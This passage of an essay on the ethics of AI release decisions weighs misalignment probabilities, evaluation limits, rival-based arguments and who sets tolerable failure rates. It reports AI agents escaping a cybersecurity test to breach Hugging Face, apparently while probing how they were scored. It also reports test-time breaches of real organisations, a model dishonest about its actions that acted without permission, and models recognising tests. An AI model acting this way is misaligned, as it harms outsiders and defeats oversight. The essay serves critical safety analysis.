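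0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 1 in 125.

If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is at most 1 in 25,000. Both readers might call the risk low, but their estimates differ by a factor of 200, which could easily reverse the result of an expected-value calculation.

Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four lines of evidence, each of which it thinks makes severe hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They include experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. To see how weak evidence can combine, suppose that the odds start even, that two lines would each reduce the probability to 20% by themselves and that the other two would each reduce it to 30%. If the four are independent, the odds of misalignment are

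(0.2/0.8)² × (0.3/0.7)² ≈ 0.0115,

which is a probability of about 1.1%. But a mistake could affect all four. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If all the evidence came from models that behaved well because they recognised a test, four lines might be worth little more than one, and the probability would be nearer 20%.

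Outside evaluators could help, but only with the questions they investigate. Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that external evaluators had tested the model before release. One of them was METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It had access for ten working days and used five tasks to investigate whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR's work therefore supports the statement about AI research, but not the "low" rating for misalignment.

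Anthropic's safety claims also depend on what it is releasing. Anthropic announced that the model had the best scores so far on its automated behaviour audit. The Anthropic system card also reports that, when the model worked as an agent without the safeguards added for customers, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results are compatible. Anthropic is deploying the model with its safeguards, so evidence about the model alone cannot settle whether the combination is safe.

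### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in an environment it presumed was isolated. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the resulting breach reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

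OpenAI probably believed that the test environment's isolation would hold, and it also seems to have used this as a premise in deciding what to monitor. In August it wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on employees' use of advanced models and on major training runs, because it considered these the riskiest work. A test in a sealed environment would have seemed to need less monitoring. In November OpenAI said that the incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone, and that it now monitored its models in most settings.

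Isolation is a particularly risky premise for a cybersecurity test, because the better a model is at breaking into computers, the more likely it is to get out of the test. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model is weak at this, that a weak model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and that a strong one has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of an escape is then

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.005.

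About 98% of this risk comes from the possibility that the model is strong, and the developer is running the test to find out whether it is. A developer uncertain enough to need the test should not base its containment plans on the result it expects.

Hugging Face and its customers were exposed to this risk without agreeing to it. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A developer cannot warn people about a breach it has not noticed, so it owes it to outsiders, as well as to itself, to monitor its agents.

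On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic had relied on the premise that the tests were set up correctly, and again the people exposed had not agreed to anything. Unless Anthropic had already told them privately, some victims may have gone more than three months without knowing who had entered their systems. Such a delay, if avoidable, is a further wrong because people who know about a breach can check for damage, protect themselves and demand compensation.

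*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more contained failure. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company presents this as evidence for learning through gradual deployment. The argument is stronger when the first users are employees who know that the model is experimental than when a mistake reaches another company.

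### Reasons for stopping and going ahead

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company also required its strictest security for work on a forthcoming model, Astra, because it had determined that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability. That possibility made caution reasonable whether or not OpenAI believed Astra had reached that level, because a mistake could do so much harm.

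In September OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was sometimes dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI therefore had direct evidence against release, not just a lack of evidence for it.

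Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was normal because the model would not have been good for users. If this was the main reason, the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that its customers liked but that endangered other people. The pause in training is better evidence that OpenAI will accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, because the company says it lost ground to competitors.

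The reasons for releasing a model also include the interests of people outside the company. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI should advance at a pace that keeps safety practices ahead of what models can do. He thinks this would manage the risks while delivering benefits in biology and medicine and keeping pace with China. If a model would speed up the search for a treatment, patients are among those harmed by a delay. But Amodei's reasons concern the pace of AI development in general. To justify a particular release, a developer would have to show how much that model contributes to these benefits and how much would be lost by waiting another month.

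In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for developing more dangerous models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Two developers with equally dangerous models and the same test results could therefore both follow this policy and act differently because only one has a significant lead, even though they are justified in believing the same things about their models.

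### Whether rivals would do it anyway

Developers often defend releasing a model by saying that if they stop, others will go ahead anyway. A rival's plans are not evidence about the model, so this argument gives no reason to believe that the model is safe. It is also a poor reason to take the model's safety as a premise, because a developer that did so would leave out precautions such as an alarm and a recall plan, which it needs just as much if a rival releases something similar. But a developer with good evidence that a rival will go ahead may reasonably take that as a premise.

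That premise could affect what the developer should do. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival will release an equivalent system if the firm does not, with the same benefits and the same defect. The firm's own release then makes a difference only if the rival holds back. With *p*, *b* and *c* as before, the expected value of deploying is

(1 − *r*)(*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*).

If a rival may release the same system anyway, the expected value of the firm's release is its original expected value multiplied by the chance that the rival does not release. This makes the decision less important, but does not turn a bad release into a good one. For example, if a system would save half a life if safe and kill a thousand people if not, and has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, releasing it has an expected result of about −0.5 lives. If a rival is 90% likely to release the same system, the expected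 result is about −0.05 lives.

To justify the release, the firm must identify a benefit that the rival would not provide. If that benefit is worth 0.1 lives, the total becomes positive, at about 0.05. The benefit might be public, such as keeping a more careful company at the forefront of the field. But it might also be the firm's profits, and a small private gain can then be enough to justify the release because the argument makes every other consideration look small. The argument also assumes that one release replaces the other. If the two systems have different defects, the public faces both risks, and the rival's release does not reduce the harm the firm causes.

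OpenAI had adopted a restricted version of the argument in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk does not rise. This policy is easier to defend than one based on predictions about rivals, because a rival has to act first and OpenAI must not increase the overall risk.

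Predictions about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers would each stop if the other did. If each predicts that the other will continue, both will continue and both predictions will be correct. An agreement could make those predictions false. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, and thezvi suggested that Anthropic should meanwhile hold back its largest models as long as OpenAI was being cautious.

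On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To measure progress, it suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has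 published, because they come from its internal code. Developers that cannot check whether their rivals are respecting a limit may go back to assuming that they aren't.

Even if a developer correctly predicts that a rival would release a similar system, that does not justify its own release to the people put at risk. Clifford's shipowner could not have excused himself to the emigrants by pointing out that another owner would have sold them passage on an equally rotten ship.

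### One release with many uses

Someone who uses an AI model for one task faces one small risk, but its developer decides for millions of tasks at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this difference in scale can change how much risk is reasonable. She asks whether an artificial agent acts for an individual, such as a car's owner, or for someone who controls many agents together, such as a designer or regulator.

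In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves more lives on average, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks many people would choose to save one for certain, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. She then considers a designer who has to settle 100 such choices in advance, all in the same way and with independent outcomes. Always taking the safe option will save 100 people, while always taking the gamble will save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that the designer should choose the gamble.

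If Thoma is right, designers who copy what a careful individual would do may cause more deaths overall, while those who follow the averages will impose choices that individual users might reasonably have rejected. She does not think that dividing responsibility between designers and users avoids the problem, because somebody still has to decide which way to describe the choice. A developer controls every copy of its model, so there is a strong case for judging the release as a whole.

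The case for following the averages depends on the outcomes being independent, as Thoma makes clear. Her other example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying will kill about 300 people and changing about 200, and changing is almost certain to do better. But suppose that all the cars depend on one piece of software, so that a given manoeuvre is either fatal in every case or harmless in every case:

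| | Expected deaths | What may happen if the cases are independent | What may happen if they share one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 300 | Close to 300 deaths | 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths |
| Change lanes | 200 | Close to 200 deaths | 0.1% chance of 200,000 deaths |

The averages are the same, but repetition no longer makes it nearly certain that changing lanes will save lives. The regulator faces the same choice as the individual driver, with 100,000 times as many deaths at stake. If the driver may reasonably prefer to rule out the worst outcome, the regulator may too. So Thoma's argument does not show that a developer must choose the option with the better average outcome when all copies of a model share a flaw.

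Most releases carry both kinds of risk. Suppose a model that gives medical advice has a million users. Its ordinary mistakes kill 1 in 100,000 of them, independently, and there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000. Each risk accounts for ten expected deaths. A trial with enough users will show how common the ordinary mistakes are, and the developer can weigh those deaths against the lives that good advice saves. The hidden flaw may not appear in the trial at all, and if it exists, every user is exposed at the same time. A total of 20 expected deaths hides this difference. The Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents joined the same attack, is a reason not to assume that failures are independent.

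Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, think that reviewers should judge the deployment rather than the model. They compare an assistant that rewrites a meeting note with one that carries out a transaction on a customer's account. Both might use the same model, but an error in the note is easy to correct, so the transaction needs stricter checks. They put a price on failures such as a mistaken refund, but they set a maximum probability for severe harms, and no benefit can offset a breach of that limit. In Jeffrey's approach, by contrast, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite loss.

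Judging each deployment separately makes sense for ordinary errors, because the harm they cause depends on how the model is used. But a flaw shared by every copy affects people taking notes, banks and hospitals at the same time, so someone must also assess all the deployments together. No single customer can do this, because each knows only its own use.

### Who sets the tolerable failure rate

Under Abbas and colleagues' method, someone must choose the maximum probabilities. OpenAI makes a similar choice itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high-risk capabilities. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. These people may know more about the model than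 anyone else, but they cannot determine from that knowledge how much danger the public should tolerate.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority, rather than the developer, set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system may operate. Engineers would then test whether the system meets the limit. Levy and Perl's model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They say that no major framework for regulating AI sets a comparable number.

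Setting a maximum failure rate does not make it possible to verify that a system meets it. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours from operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Even 10,000 copies running continuously would need about 34 years. Levy and Perl avoid this long wait by estimating the failure rate from how a model's confidence scores vary when its inputs change slightly. But their method assumes a particular statistical distribution, which they admit does not always hold, and it excludes deliberate attacks. It is better suited to an automatic brake, which is their example, than to an agent that may be looking for a way around its restrictions.

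OpenAI itself has called for the public to decide the largest questions. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes it as saying that whether to proceed with self-improving AI must depend on "informed democratic choices" and on the ability to preserve human control. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's November proposal calls for society to decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. Companies will continue to make the decision until these questions are settled.

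People can also challenge release decisions in court. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by third parties. He told OpenAI to "Stop calling it safe". thezvi is unsure that the lawsuit has merit and thinks it conflates several complaints. A court can still make a company justify itself to people it has endangered, which no internal review does. Courts are less suited to choosing a failure rate for a whole industry, because they hear one dispute at a time.

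The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Scientific consensus would be evidence about safety, while public support would bear on whether developers have permission to proceed. Neither can replace the other, because the public may support a project that most experts consider reckless or reject one that experts are confident in.

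Public support is not the same as everyone's consent, and it also matters which public decides. If superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, a vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of those exposed. The signatories do not specify whether the support must come from one country or the whole world.
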